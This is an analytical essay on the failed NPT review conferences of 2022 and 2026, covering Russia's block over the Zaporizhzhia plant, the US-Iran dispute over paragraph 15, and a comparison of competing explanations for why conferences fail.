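The tenth review conference was due to meet in the spring of 2020, but the pandemic delayed it until August 2022. Russia had invaded Ukraine that February. In March its troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, the largest in Europe, where Ukrainian staff kept working under occupation. News of shelling at the plant arrived as the first week of the conference ended, and Russia and Ukraine blamed each other.

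Ukraine is a non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, so the IAEA has to be able to check the nuclear material at the plant. After the occupation, its inspectors needed access to a site that a foreign army controlled. The invasion also broke promises that Russia had made when Ukraine joined the treaty. Ukraine had Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory after the Soviet Union broke up, and it agreed to give them up. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it.

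*10th NPT Review Conference* (Mukhatzhanova, 2022) describes a calmer meeting than most delegations had expected. In the years before, delegations had increasingly traded accusations through the right of reply, which lets a government answer criticism on the spot. American diplomats said beforehand that they would not engage in repeated rounds of replies, and the conference president, Gustavo Zlauvinen of Argentina, worked to "keep the temperature down". Egypt and the United States also settled their wording on the Middle East zone early.

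### Taking Russia's name out of the draft

Ukraine and dozens of other countries wanted the document to hold Russia responsible for the danger at the plant, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Blocks NPT Conference Consensus Over Ukraine*. Russia wanted the plant left out. On 18 August its delegate told the committee on nuclear energy that any paragraph on Ukraine, however "nominally neutral", would start arguments that would "destroy any chance for consensus". Zlauvinen kept the subject in and looked for wording that accused nobody directly.

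Two committees had drafted language on the plant by mid-August, according to the Arms Control Association's *State Parties Fail to Achieve Consensus at The NPT Review Conference* (2022). The safeguards committee called for the competent Ukrainian authorities to regain control. The nuclear energy committee's language was milder and encouraged members to support the IAEA's efforts to "improve" the safety and security of Ukrainian facilities.

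On 22 August the United States questioned whether a consensus document was worth having without the passage on Ukrainian control, while Russia called that passage unacceptable. None of the three committees could agree on a report. That night Zlauvinen issued a combined draft of 34 pages, and about two dozen states negotiated over it at the Finnish mission until the early hours of Thursday 25 August. He issued two more versions that day, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2022 NPT Review Conference* (2022).

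At one point in the last week, the draft called on Russia by name to return control of the plant to Ukraine. Zlauvinen took the name out again on 25 August, the Hiroshima Peace Media Center reported. The final version, which survives as the United Nations' *Working paper of the President on the Final Document* (2022), mentions Ukraine in six places:

- Paragraph 34 expresses "grave concern" about military activities at or near Ukrainian nuclear sites and about "the loss of control by the competent Ukrainian authorities" as a result. It adds that this loss keeps Ukraine and the IAEA from ensuring effective and safe safeguards.
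- Paragraph 35 supports the IAEA's efforts to get its inspectors in.
- Paragraph 99 expresses "grave concern" about the safety and security of Ukraine's facilities.
- Paragraph 144 reaffirms that all nuclear-weapon states should keep their security assurances, including those in the Budapest Memorandum.
- Paragraph 187.50 stresses the "paramount importance" of control by Ukraine's competent authorities.
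- Paragraph 187.95 encourages members to support the IAEA's efforts to "restore" the safety and security of Ukraine's facilities "within its internationally recognized borders".

None of these paragraphs contains the words "invasion" or "occupation". Russia is named elsewhere in the document, in passages on arms control with the United States and on a reserve of uranium fuel. Paragraph 144 is addressed to all five nuclear-weapon states, although only Russia had sent troops into Ukraine.

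The six paragraphs were still clearly about Russia, and in some ways the wording had become firmer. "Improve" had turned into "restore", which implies that someone had damaged the plant's safety. The phrase about recognised borders covers Crimea, which Russia annexed in 2014. Russia evidently objected to more than being named. It would have avoided a direct accusation, but it would still have had to agree that Ukraine should control the plant. A month after the conference, Russia declared that it had annexed the whole Zaporizhzhia region.

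### Russia's five paragraphs

On the morning of Friday 26 August, many delegations thought they were about to adopt the document. Governments that disliked other passages had bargained with Zlauvinen until the final version came out on Thursday evening. Russia had apparently not looked for compromise wording on Ukraine, and Mukhatzhanova writes that the lack of change in those paragraphs seemed to suggest agreement. This was weak evidence of agreement, because on 18 August Russia had asked for the paragraphs to be deleted, and on 22 August it had rejected the language again.

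Zlauvinen learned of Russia's specific objections around midday. He opened the closing meeting at 5.40 p.m. and immediately suspended it for more talks. When it resumed at 7.20, he had the members adopt most of the procedural report section by section. According to the official record, the United Nations' *第 13 次会议简要记录* (2022), he then told the members that one state had informed him of its objections only that day, and asked whether they wished to adopt the substantive text. He did not name Russia, but it now had to object in public or let the document pass.

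Russia's delegate replied that there was no consensus. He objected to five paragraphs, which he called political, and said Russia wanted to amend them, not delete them. He also said Russia had made the same proposals throughout the conference, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier requests for deletion.

He did not list the five paragraphs, and accounts differ on which he meant. The UN's press account, *Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Conference Ends without Adopting Substantive Outcome Document*, points to the five on Ukraine's nuclear facilities. The Arms Control Association's *UN Member State Reactions at the Close of the 2022 NPT Review* (2022) mentions only paragraphs 34 and 187.50, the two on Ukrainian control. Zlauvinen himself said the next day that Russia had also wanted changes on the Budapest Memorandum, according to a report by the Russian agency Sputnik, carried by LatestLY.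 If he was right and Russia objected to only five paragraphs, it could have accepted one of the six on Ukraine.

Later in the meeting Igor Vishnevetsky, a Russian foreign ministry official, explained his government's reasons. He argued that the draft satisfied nobody and that adopting it would do more harm than having no document. It omitted developments that mattered to Russia, such as the end of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the stationing of American nuclear weapons in allied countries. He said the committee chairs had kept Russian proposals out of their drafts, even in brackets, while keeping passages that other delegations plainly could not accept. His main complaint was about Ukraine and its supporters. In the English text from the Russian Mission to the UN, he accused them of making the conference a "political hostage" and called their language on Ukraine "a pure provocation"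 on issues not directly related to the NPT.

Vishnevetsky was right that the draft contained nothing on American weapons in allied countries. His claim that the plant was not directly related to the treaty is much weaker, because Article III requires safeguards on this kind of facility.

Russia also insisted that many other delegations opposed the text, but the speeches that followed did not support this claim. Costa Rica, Colombia and the Philippines said they had been ready to join the consensus despite their disappointment. Egypt said the same on behalf of the New Agenda Coalition, though with reluctance. Even Syria, a Russian ally that spent much of its speech attacking Western governments, said it had been willing to accept the document.

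Mukhatzhanova thinks that Russia decided early to reject any reference to Ukraine, and then waited for the conference to collapse over something else. By Friday morning no other government had threatened to reject the document, so Russia had to do it alone. She presents this as an inference, but it would explain why Russia objected late and why its diplomats took little part in the talks on other subjects.

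A second article in the same journal, the Arms Control Association's *10th NPT Review Conference*, puts more of the blame on Russia's critics. It argues that some participants, mostly EU members, damaged the search for consensus by raising Ukraine in the plenary and in all three committees. They did raise it constantly. But a document that left out the plant would also have needed consensus, and Ukraine and its supporters could have blocked it just as Russia blocked this one.

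The draft included a plan for a working group on improving the review process. After Russia objected to the draft, Zlauvinen put this plan to the members separately, and they approved it along with the dates of the next review cycle.

France then read a statement on behalf of 55 states and the European Union that condemned Russia by name and demanded that it withdraw its forces and return the plant. A joint statement needs only its signatories' agreement, so this one could include everything Zlauvinen had taken out. However, fewer than a third of the treaty's members signed it. Brazil, Egypt, Indonesia, Mexico and South Africa did not, although none had objected to the milder paragraphs in the draft.

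### What else was in the 2022 draft

The last paragraph of the draft listed 102 points for the future, about forty of them on disarmament. Only one of these set a deadline, for Russia and the United States to negotiate a successor to New START before it expired in 2026. The nuclear-weapon states were also to report on their disarmament twice in every review cycle. They would have committed to avoid "inflammatory rhetoric" about using nuclear weapons and to keep these weapons at the "lowest possible alert levels".

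Many non-nuclear-weapon states wanted targets and timelines, but the nuclear-weapon states rejected them altogether. Mukhatzhanova adds that the states asking for targets proposed few if any specific ones. Supporters of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a 2017 ban that no nuclear-armed state has joined, settled for a paragraph recording that the treaty exists and is in force. They had announced before the conference that they would not make the treaty the centre of the debate.

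A dispute over submarines could have been as awkward as the one over the plant. In September 2021 Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States had announced that Australia would acquire nuclear-powered submarines under a partnership called AUKUS. British and American submarines run on highly enriched uranium, which can also be used in bombs. The standard safeguards agreement lets a country withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a military use other than weapons if it first makes a special arrangement with the IAEA. No non-nuclear-weapon state had yet put a nuclear-powered submarine into service. China repeatedly warned of the proliferation risk, and Indonesia and Malaysia asked pointed questions.

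A small group of the governments concerned negotiated the wording directly and produced three sentences in paragraph 36. Members noted that naval nuclear propulsion "is of interest" to them and that open dialogue about it is important. Non-nuclear-weapon states that pursue it "should engage with the IAEA in an open and transparent manner".

The paragraph does not mention Australia, and it would apply equally to Brazil, which has its own submarine programme. China got the subject into the document for later conferences to take up. The three partners gave up very little, because they said they were already consulting the IAEA. The members could not have settled the dispute over Zaporizhzhia this way, because Russia would have had to accept that it should give something up.

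### Two accused members in 2026

In 2026 the conference president had to deal with two members, the United States and Iran, that accused each other. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States bombed three of them later that month. Israel and the United States went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, two months before the review conference opened in New York.

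The United States wanted the conference to repeat the criticism of Iran. On the first day it objected at length to Iran's nomination as one of 35 vice-presidents, a largely ceremonial post, and said that Iran "can never be allowed to have a nuclear weapon". *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that many other states, including Western ones, wanted the document to express concern about the IAEA board's finding.

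Iran's own complaint was that a nuclear-weapon state and an ally that has never joined the treaty had bombed sites under IAEA safeguards in a country without nuclear weapons. It argued that the attacks violated international law and basic principles of nuclear safety. Its delegate told the closing meeting that the attackers were misusing the conference to "distort reality" by claiming that Iran had been two weeks away from a bomb.

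The first draft by the president, Do Hung Viet, had passages on Iran's non-compliance and undeclared nuclear material, and others on the attacks. By the last day he had replaced them all with one unagreed paragraph, number 15, in square brackets.

Elbahtimy reproduces the paragraph in full. It begins with general statements about the importance of safeguards and expresses "serious concern with unresolved non-compliance" without naming any state. It then calls for a prompt return to compliance and ends by emphasising "in this context" that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". *Failure of UN talks on nuclear nonproliferation* (2026), a news agency report in L'Orient Today, said the mention of Iran's non-compliance was gone. This is only narrowly true, because "in this context" ties Iran to the general complaint about non-compliance.

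The last clause did more than restate Iran's existing promise under Article II not to acquire nuclear weapons. The draft singled out Iran, although every other non-nuclear-weapon state has made the same promise. The word "never" also goes further than Article II, which binds a country only while it remains a member, and Article X allows any member to withdraw.

According to diplomats who spoke to Flatoff and Kimball, the United States insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran rejected that language and also objected that Viet had removed the condemnation of the attacks. The compromise kept a weakened version of the American complaint but only general wording about attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities, which did not mention Iran or the countries that had attacked it.

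### From thirteen pages to eight

Viet had tried to avoid such disputes by keeping his text short. He based the first draft on principles and cut it with each revision, from 13 pages to eight, compared with 36 for the 2022 document. The table draws on Elbahtimy and on the UN's account of the closing meeting, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Last draft |
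|---|---|---|
| Zaporizhzhia plant | Reference to the IAEA's five principles for protecting it | Only general language on nuclear safety in armed conflict |
| North Korea | Call for a Korean Peninsula without nuclear weapons | Nothing |
| Nuclear sharing | Concern, including about possible new arrangements | Nothing |
| US and Russian arsenals | Call to negotiate a successor to New START | "Constructive dialogue" that could help later arms control talks |
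| Modernisation and expansion of arsenals | Criticism | Removed or weakened |
| Human control over nuclear weapons | A reference to maintaining it | Nothing |

Different governments benefited from different cuts. Flatoff and Kimball write that the references to North Korea and Zaporizhzhia were removed in the final round, apparently because Russia objected. The passage on Zaporizhzhia was far milder than the one Russia had blocked in 2022. The IAEA's five principles include not attacking the plant, not firing from it and not keeping heavy weapons there, but they do not address who should control it. Russia still opposed them, which supports Mukhatzhanova's view that no reference to the plant would have been neutral enough in 2022.

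The loss of the passage on North Korea is more surprising, because North Korea takes no part in the conferences and could not defend itself. The 2022 draft had devoted five paragraphs to the country and condemned its six nuclear tests. By 2026 Russia had signed a defence treaty with North Korea, and Russia protected it much as the United States had protected Israel in 2015.

Under nuclear sharing, the United States stations nuclear bombs in allied countries that have none of their own, and those countries' air forces train to deliver them. Critics think the practice violates the treaty, while several Western European governments argued at the conference that it complies. Removing the reference to nuclear sharing from the text therefore suited the United States and its allies.

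According to Flatoff and Kimball, all five nuclear-weapon states worked to cut the disarmament language, even though they were openly quarrelling over their arsenals. The United States also tried to remove the text's support for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but most members resisted and the language stayed in.

### Viet's choice on the last day

Viet issued his last draft at midnight, at the start of Friday 22 May. After a day of consultations, he reopened the plenary at about five in the afternoon and announced that he would not put the text forward for adoption. "No one [state] blocked consensus because I realized there was not consensus," he told reporters afterwards. He said he had other options but wanted to remain neutral.

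The president's concern about neutrality makes sense because he controlled the wording. Iran would have had to object if he had presented the draft with the sentence on Iran, and the United States would probably have objected if he had removed it. Either way, his wording of a single paragraph would have determined which government took the public blame.

Zlauvinen faced a similar choice in 2022, since Ukraine or its supporters would probably have rejected a draft that left out the plant. But every member except one was prepared to accept his text, so presenting it showed where the membership stood. Viet could not count on that much support. He acknowledged difficulties with more than one section, and Elbahtimy thinks several other disagreements could also have blocked the draft.

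Withholding the text let both sides claim to have been reasonable. The American delegate accused Iran of holding the other members "hostage" and said his government had been "prepared to join the consensus" on the last draft. That was easy to say because the draft contained the sentence his government wanted, and nobody could test it. Iran blamed the United States for the attacks and for misusing the conference. Russia, which had lost nothing important in the final cuts, regretted that Viet had not presented the draft.

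Outside observers also blamed more countries than they had in 2022. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) contrasts Russia's lone refusal in 2022 with the 2026 conference, where "multiple countries were prepared to hinder progress". Still, most accounts identified the US-Iran dispute as the immediate cause of the failure. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) did so in its title on the same day. Viet's decision kept the objection out of the official record, but it did not hide the dispute from observers.

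It probably did not prevent the conference from reaching an agreement. The threat of public blame had worked on several governments in 2000, but not on Russia in 2022, when it was almost completely isolated. In 2026 both governments had just been at war and had already denounced each other in public, so neither had much to fear from one more objection.

### What the different methods cost

A general principle that names no state also applies to states other than the accused, and those states may reject it. In 2022 Western governments wanted to condemn Russia's threats to use nuclear weapons. Austria, Ireland and most developing countries wanted to condemn all such threats, because they feared that singling out Russia's would make the threats behind ordinary nuclear deterrence seem legitimate. The broader wording would have covered the policies of every nuclear-weapon state and its allies.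 The final draft condemned no threats and only expressed concern that the danger of nuclear use had grown.

Wording that doesn't name the accused state can also lose the support of the state accusing it. The 2022 draft expressed concern about "cases of non-compliance" without naming any, and advised members to take their evidence to the IAEA. Iran and the United States were both prepared to accept that. By 2026 the IAEA's board had considered the evidence and ruled against Iran, so similar wording would have offered the United States less than the board's ruling already did.

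Leaving Russia unnamed in the 2022 draft helped keep the support of nearly every state. The United States complained that the draft played down the situation at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, and Ukraine lost the explicit reference to Russia, but both were ready to adopt the text. Other governments accepted the omission because the draft still demanded Ukrainian control of the plant. Only Russia refused to adopt the text, and it did so because of that demand. Russia could have allowed adoption and recorded its disagreement in a speech, as Iraq did in 2000, but it would then have joined a consensus that Ukraine should control the plant.

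Each cut to the draft document in 2026 satisfied one government but disappointed several others. Japan, South Korea and some European states were very unhappy about the final round of cuts. South Korea's delegate regretted that the document could not convey "even a simple message" about North Korea. Many non-nuclear-weapon states were just as displeased with the vague language on arms control, and some of the treaty's traditional supporters no longer cared much whether the document passed. Elbahtimy writes that everyone was disappointed, but no one was distraught.

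The cuts also made the remaining dispute harder to solve. After Viet had removed North Korea and Zaporizhzhia, the sentence on Iran stood out more, and Iran could ask why its objections had not been accepted when Russia's had. The governments that might have pressed Iran or the United States to give way had less reason to do so for a text that left out their own concerns.

Withholding the text spared the members a public confrontation, and some delegations thanked Viet for not deepening the divisions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 9* (2026). It angered the United States, whose delegate complained that other members had "bowed to a violator's demands". Governments that could have tolerated the draft also had no chance to show it, whereas Costa Rica, Syria and many others had done so in 2022.

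The accusers could also stop asking a review conference to judge a current conflict. Kimball argues that members cannot resolve the dispute over Iran there and should deal with it through separate diplomacy. Chatham House points to the 1985 conference as a precedent. Israel had destroyed a safeguarded reactor in Iraq four years earlier, and the Cold War arsenals were near their peak, yet the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to reach agreement. The comparison is limited because Israel had no seat in 1985 and no member had to accept criticism of its own attack. In 2026, one of the two attackers was a member and could block the text.

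## Working out why a conference failed

The conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 each ended in a dispute over a few sentences, about the Middle East zone, the Zaporizhzhia plant and Iran respectively. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, describes each conference as deadlocked over a single regional issue. Other observers think the members would have failed to agree anyway, and these disputes only determined which government objected. Anyone who wants to repair the review process has to know which view is right, because keeping regional disputes off the agenda would not help much if the underlying disagreement is over broken promises.

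### The last objection and the cause behind it

The last objection is usually easy to identify, and writers often call it the proximate cause. Kingston Reif, a researcher at RAND, used that term in War on the Rocks for the American insistence on singling out Iran in 2026. But an objection caused the failure only if the other members would have adopted the text without it. If another government would have objected anyway, the last objection only determined who was blamed.

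Russia's objection in 2022 comes closest to being a real cause. By the last morning no other government had threatened to reject the draft, so the members would probably have adopted it if there had been no war in Ukraine. The same reasoning doesn't work for the 2005 conference, because its members never had a complete text to accept or reject.

Comparing failures with successes also helps. Members argued about Israel and Iraq in 2000 and about the Middle East zone in 2010, and they reached agreement both times, so a regional dispute is not enough to make a conference fail. Anyone who blames a failure on such a dispute also has to explain why negotiators could not settle it that year.

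### Six explanations

Participants and observers have offered six main explanations, and many of them believe more than one.

- Regional disputes prevent agreement, as Goodman says of the last three conferences.
- The nuclear-weapon states have not kept their disarmament promises. Rauf (2026), in *The Bomb Wins Again*, considers this the real problem and Iran only the trigger. The New Agenda Coalition complained in 2005 that the CTBT was not in force, that talks on fissile material had not begun, and that most weapons cuts were neither irreversible nor verifiable. Arms Control Today's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (2017) puts unfulfilled disarmament commitments first among four factors undermining the treaty.
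- The major powers are on bad terms. Dhanapala and Duarte (2015), in *Is There a Future for the NPT?*, argue that agreement depends more on the level of tension among them than on skilful drafting.
- The US government of the day is hostile to the disarmament agenda. After the 2005 conference, the Arms Control Association called for a "more balanced, pragmatic, and flexible strategy" from Washington.
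- The conference was badly prepared or badly chaired. Johnson said this of 2005, and Rauf's essay for SIPRI listed "an absence of leadership" among the causes in 2015.
- The consensus practice lets one government stop everyone else. A commentary from the European Leadership Network on the 2022 conference called President Zlauvinen's reluctance to hold a vote "the final nail in the coffin".

Several of these people had something to defend. Dhanapala presided over the 1995 conference and Duarte over the 2005 one, and critics had blamed Duarte's chairing for its failure. Countryman, who criticises Egypt and the president of the 2015 conference, belonged to the delegation that blocked the text. Andrei Belousov, who led the Russian delegation in 2026, blamed Israel and the United States, among other things, in the interview *Уже в течение первых недель выявились острые, а порой неразрешимые противоречия*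 (Chernenko 2026). Their accounts may still be right, but comparing the conferences is a better test than any one participant's opinion.

For a failed conference, "fits" in the table means the supposed cause was present and helped prevent agreement, and "fails" means it was absent or made little difference. For the successful conferences of 2000 and 2010, "fits" means the supposed cause was absent or much weaker, and "fails" means members agreed in spite of it. The marks are judgements, and a few could reasonably be reversed.

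| Explanation | 2000 (agreed) | 2005 (failed) | 2010 (agreed) | 2015 (failed) | 2022 (failed) | 2026 (failed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional dispute | Fails | Partly | Fails | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Unkept disarmament promises | Fails | Fits | Fails | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Bad relations among major powers | Partly | Fails | Fits | Partly | Fits | Partly |
| US government hostile to the disarmament agenda | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fails | Fails | Partly |
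| Poor preparation or chairing | Partly | Fits | Fits | Partly | Fails | Fails |
| Consensus practice | Fails | Fits | Fails | Fits | Fits | Partly |

### How the explanations hold up

Regional disputes explain the last three failures but not the two successes. The cause of the 2005 failure is less clear. Dhanapala and Duarte say the immediate cause was Middle Eastern countries' frustration over the zone, while Johnson gives most weight to the dispute over the outcome of the 2000 conference. Egypt cared about both, which may explain the difference, but the wording that held up the agenda concerned the earlier conferences.

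Unkept promises explain much of the failure in 2005, when the non-aligned states refused to let the United States drop the thirteen steps. But the conferences of 2000 and 2010 succeeded despite many unkept promises. In 2000 these included the CTBT and the ban on fissile material that members had asked for in 1995, and in 2010 most of the thirteen steps were still undone. At both conferences the nuclear-weapon states accepted new commitments, which made it easier for the other states to overlook the old ones.

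In 2026 the drafts instead grew weaker. Rauf compared them and found that "reaffirmed" had become "recalled" where members referred to their past commitments, and that "urge" had become "call on" in passages addressed to the nuclear-weapon states. The American delegate told the closing meeting, "This is called the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, not the nuclear disarmament treaty".

This explains why the draft was weak but not why it failed, since the states that wanted more disarmament were not part of the final deadlock. In a press release, the Arms Control Association attributes the lack of an agreed document to the dispute between the United States and Iran, and the lack of new commitments to the "intransigence" of the five nuclear-weapon states.

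Tension among the major powers explains a conference's outcome less reliably than Dhanapala and Duarte suggest. They credit the 2000 agreement partly to détente, although American missile defence plans were alarming Russia and China at the time. Johnson thinks the political climate was about as bad in 2000 as in 2005, and that the main governments tried harder to find compromises in 2000. Earlier conferences fit the theory even less well. Members agreed in 1985 despite the Cold War and failed to agree in 1990, when it was ending.

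Gibbons (2021), a political scientist, attributes this to the strong interest the United States and the Soviet Union shared in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, which outweighed their other differences during the Cold War. In her account, cooperation continued until Russia's incursion into Ukraine in 2014, though it showed signs of strain by 2012, when Russia challenged a reform of IAEA safeguards that it had earlier supported. If she is right, the 2005 conference failed while Washington and Moscow were still working together on non-proliferation.

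The theory fits events after 2014 better, but not perfectly. Countryman suspects the quarrel over Ukraine may have been one reason Russia worked on its 2015 compromise text only with Egypt, but he also notes that Russia and the United States were cooperating well on Iran at the time.

A change of government in Washington explains the contrast between 2005 and 2010 better than anything else, but it cannot explain 2015, because the Obama administration was in office for both the 2010 success and the 2015 failure. As Meier points out, it compromised with Egypt in 2010 but refused to do so in 2015. Its priorities in the Middle East had changed more than its general attitude to disarmament. In 2022 the Biden administration was ready to adopt the text, but the conference still failed. Because the conferences work by consensus, every success has needed the consent of all the other participants as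 well as the United States.

Good preparation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a conference to succeed. The 2000 conference succeeded. Expectations beforehand had been very low, partly because of a "disastrous" preparatory session in 1998, according to a 2005 paper from IAI, an Italian research institute. The 2026 conference failed even though President Viet circulated his draft early and consulted all the groups instead of a chosen few. Rauf calls his leadership the conference's only bright spot. Bandarra concludes in *No Consensus, Again* (2026) that the old political disagreements prevailed over these new methods.

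Chairing probably matters most when governments are already close to agreement, as they were on the last night in 2000. The European Leadership Network's commentary suggests that more openness in 2022 might have revealed Russia's resentment before it was too late. This seems doubtful, because Russia had announced its objection more than a week before the conference ended.

All six conferences followed the practice of deciding by consensus, so it cannot explain why two of them succeeded. It does explain why a single objection could block the text in 2022, when a vote would almost certainly have passed it. The practice matters less for 2026, because many governments had little enthusiasm for the draft and it is unclear how they would have voted.

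Two of these explanations combined fit the outcomes better than any of the six does alone. In both 2000 and 2010, the nuclear-weapon states offered something new on disarmament, and the governments in the worst regional dispute wanted the document enough to compromise. At least one of these conditions was missing at each of the four conferences that failed. But it is easy to find a combination that fits six cases once the results are known, and only a future conference could test this one properly.

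### Whether the final dispute hid wider discontent

Elbahtimy writes that the clashes in 2015 and 2022 "masked a wide disappointment" with weak drafts. The disappointment is well documented, but a government can dislike a text and still accept it. It is much harder to show that another government would have blocked the text if those that did had accepted it.

Many governments had reason to be unhappy in 2015. More than 150 non-nuclear-weapon states supported the humanitarian initiative, a campaign to base disarmament policy on what nuclear explosions would do to people. Two days before the conference ended, Feroukhi reported large gaps on disarmament measures, humanitarian consequences, and how the nuclear-weapon states should report. Wan writes that her final draft mostly avoided all three subjects. The European Leadership Network (2015) found only two concrete new steps on disarmament in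 it. The nuclear-weapon states would report twice in five years, and a new working group, which also had to decide by consensus, would discuss the disagreements.

The network thought a group of non-nuclear-weapon states might have blocked the text if the dispute over the zone had not come first. Rauf went a little further in his essay for SIPRI, writing that the American objection had brought "imperceptible sighs of relief" from states that found the draft too weak, because it saved them from raising "their own objections or reservations". The rumours of non-aligned discontent also suggest that the draft had other opponents. They made Countryman's delegation consider waiting for another state to object.

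The evidence that disarmament would not have blocked consensus is more direct. Four days after the conference, the CNS reported that no non-nuclear-weapon state had appeared ready to block consensus over disarmament. Henk Cor van der Kwast, who led the Dutch delegation, wrote that some delegations had strong doubts about the text on the main subjects of the treaty, "but there was agreement". Countryman believed that both nuclear and non-nuclear states were willing to accept everything except the passage on the zone. In the closing meeting, Brazil said it could support the draft "despite its shortcomings".

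Rauf's observation contradicts this less than it seems to. A diplomat can be relieved that a bad text failed even if their instructions were to accept it. Recording a reservation is also very different from blocking a document, as Russia's position in 2015 showed.

Meier concludes that nobody can know, partly because Feroukhi consulted only nineteen states on the text, including the five nuclear-weapon states. But the nineteen also included Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, all prominent critics of the nuclear-weapon states' record. If any government had been planning to block the draft over disarmament, it would probably have been one of these. The Dutch were in the group too and would have had a chance to hear of it. Van der Kwast represented a NATO country that wanted an agreement, so he may have been too optimistic, but he was better placed to judge than most. Most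 likely, the discontent was real and the text would have passed if the members had settled the dispute over the zone.

What governments said in the plenary cannot settle the matter. Consensus fails at the first objection, and after that a government can say it would have accepted the text without having to live with it. It can equally keep quiet about an objection it no longer needs to make. The record therefore gives only a minimum number of objectors. Three kinds of evidence would be stronger:

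- Written instructions from capitals for the last day would show what each delegation had orders to do. Most foreign ministries keep such papers closed for decades.
- Notes of the president's private consultations would show which governments had threatened to object before they knew that someone else would.
- A president could ask every delegation, before the closing meeting, whether it could accept the draft if the disputed passage were settled.

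The Ploughshares Monitor's *2022 NPT Review Conference fails to deliver* (2022) accepts that Russia alone blocked the text but calls this "only part of the story", because deep divisions had prevented even modest progress from the beginning. That argument concerns the weakness of the draft and does not show that any other state would have rejected it. Mukhatzhanova reports that no other state had threatened to, which suggests that none would have.

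The case for hidden disagreement is strongest for 2026. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026), Viet told reporters that the sentence on Iran was "a very important reason" for the failure, which implies that there were others. Chatham House reports that he then proposed a smaller agreement on strengthening the review process, and that Russia, China and Iran blocked this as well. The proposal had nothing to do with Iran's nuclear programme. At least two governments besides Iran were therefore willing to block an agreement in 2026, whereas in 2022 the members approved a similar step even after Russia had rejected the main text.

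### Success and failure by turns

Before 2022, some commentators explained a failed conference by pointing to the success before it, because results had seemed to alternate since 1975. After the 2015 failure, Wan wrote that members had never agreed on substance at two conferences in a row.

The review conferences never alternated perfectly between success and failure, however one counts 1995. If it was a success, as Meier has it, then 1995 and 2000 were two successes in a row, and if it was a failure, as *Why the NPT Review Conference Outcome Matters* (Wan, 2015) has it, then 1990 and 1995 were two failures in a row. The classification of 1995 also explains why totals differ. Meier finds four failures in the first nine conferences, while Dhanapala and Duarte find five. PassBlue's *Will the NPT Review End Successfully?* (2026) reports six in the first ten, where Meier's method would give five.

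Conferences could plausibly alternate between success and failure. A successful conference produces promises, and governments quarrel at the next one about why nobody has kept them. This happened with the thirteen steps in 2005 and with the promised conference on the Middle East zone in 2015. A failure can then frighten governments into compromise, as Müller thought it had in 2010. Dhanapala and Duarte trace the cycle to the treaty's discriminatory character. That can explain why the same quarrel keeps returning, but because it has not changed since 1968, it can't explain why members sometimes overcome the quarrel.

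Meier objected in 2015 that the supposed pattern made people complacent. Several nuclear-armed states were relying more heavily on their weapons and arms control had stalled, so there was no reason to expect the next conference to succeed just because the last one had failed. The next two conferences did fail. Fear of a second failure in a row may have saved the 2010 conference, but it wasn't enough in 2022, nor was fear of a third in 2026.

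The statistical evidence for a pattern was weak. Between 1975 and 2015 the result could have changed eight times from one conference to the next, and it changed seven times, however one counts 1995. If each conference had been a coin toss, at least seven changes in eight would happen about 3.5 per cent of the time, so the alternation looked like a real pattern. By 2026, after two more conferences, there had been seven changes in ten. Coin tosses would produce at least that many about 17 per cent of the time, so chance could easily produce such a result.

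The same problem affects the six explanations. A factor unrelated to the outcome, and present or absent at random, would match all six results since 2000 one time in 64. Someone who tried several dozen such factors would have a fair chance of finding one that matched perfectly. The conferences are also not independent, because the members in 2005 were arguing about what they had agreed in 2000. Going back to 1975 gives eleven cases, but the added conferences date from when the treaty was still temporary and had far fewer members.

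Even calling a conference a failure is questionable, because some governments got what they wanted. Duarte (2005), in *A President's Assessment of the 2005 NPT Review Conference*, noted that some did not regard the conference as a failure, probably because it had placed no new constraints on them. Some non-aligned states had also preferred no document to a weak one. If enough members prefer no document, asking what prevented them from agreeing is misleading.

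Systematic comparisons of the conferences are scarce. The closest is the UNIDIR commentary by Nick Arndt, which sorts the five successful outcomes into comprehensive (2000), partial (1995 and 2010) and conditional consensus (1975 and 1985). Of the 47 subjects he checks for, nine, including the comprehensive test ban, appear in all five outcomes. He finds that most successes involved some flexibility about the form of the document, and that no method guarantees success.

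But Arndt compared only successes, so he cannot show that flexibility was any rarer at the conferences that failed. Viet was also flexible in 2026, when he offered a much shorter document, but that did not help. Disputes over the test ban deadlocked the conferences of 1980 and 1990, yet the ban appears in every successful text, so the topic of a dispute does not decide the result by itself. A stronger study would code the failed drafts in the same way and record which governments opposed each disputed passage and when they said so. The drafts of 2015, 2022 and 2026 are public, but most of the governments' private objections are not.

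## Working out what a failed conference costs

Several governments have preferred no final document to a weak one, so they evidently did not expect to lose much. Most of the treaty's functions continue without an agreed final document. Diplomats disagree about whether repeated failures weaken the treaty, and this is hard to test because any damage would be slow and could have other causes.

### What carries on without a text

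After the 2026 conference, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that "the legal commitments and obligations under this Treaty remain", according to the United Nations. Non-nuclear-weapon states still must not acquire nuclear weapons, and Article VI still obliges every member to negotiate on disarmament. IAEA inspections continue after a failed review because they rest on agreements between the agency and individual governments. The reviews continue too, because members had already set the dates of the next cycle on the morning of the conference's last day.

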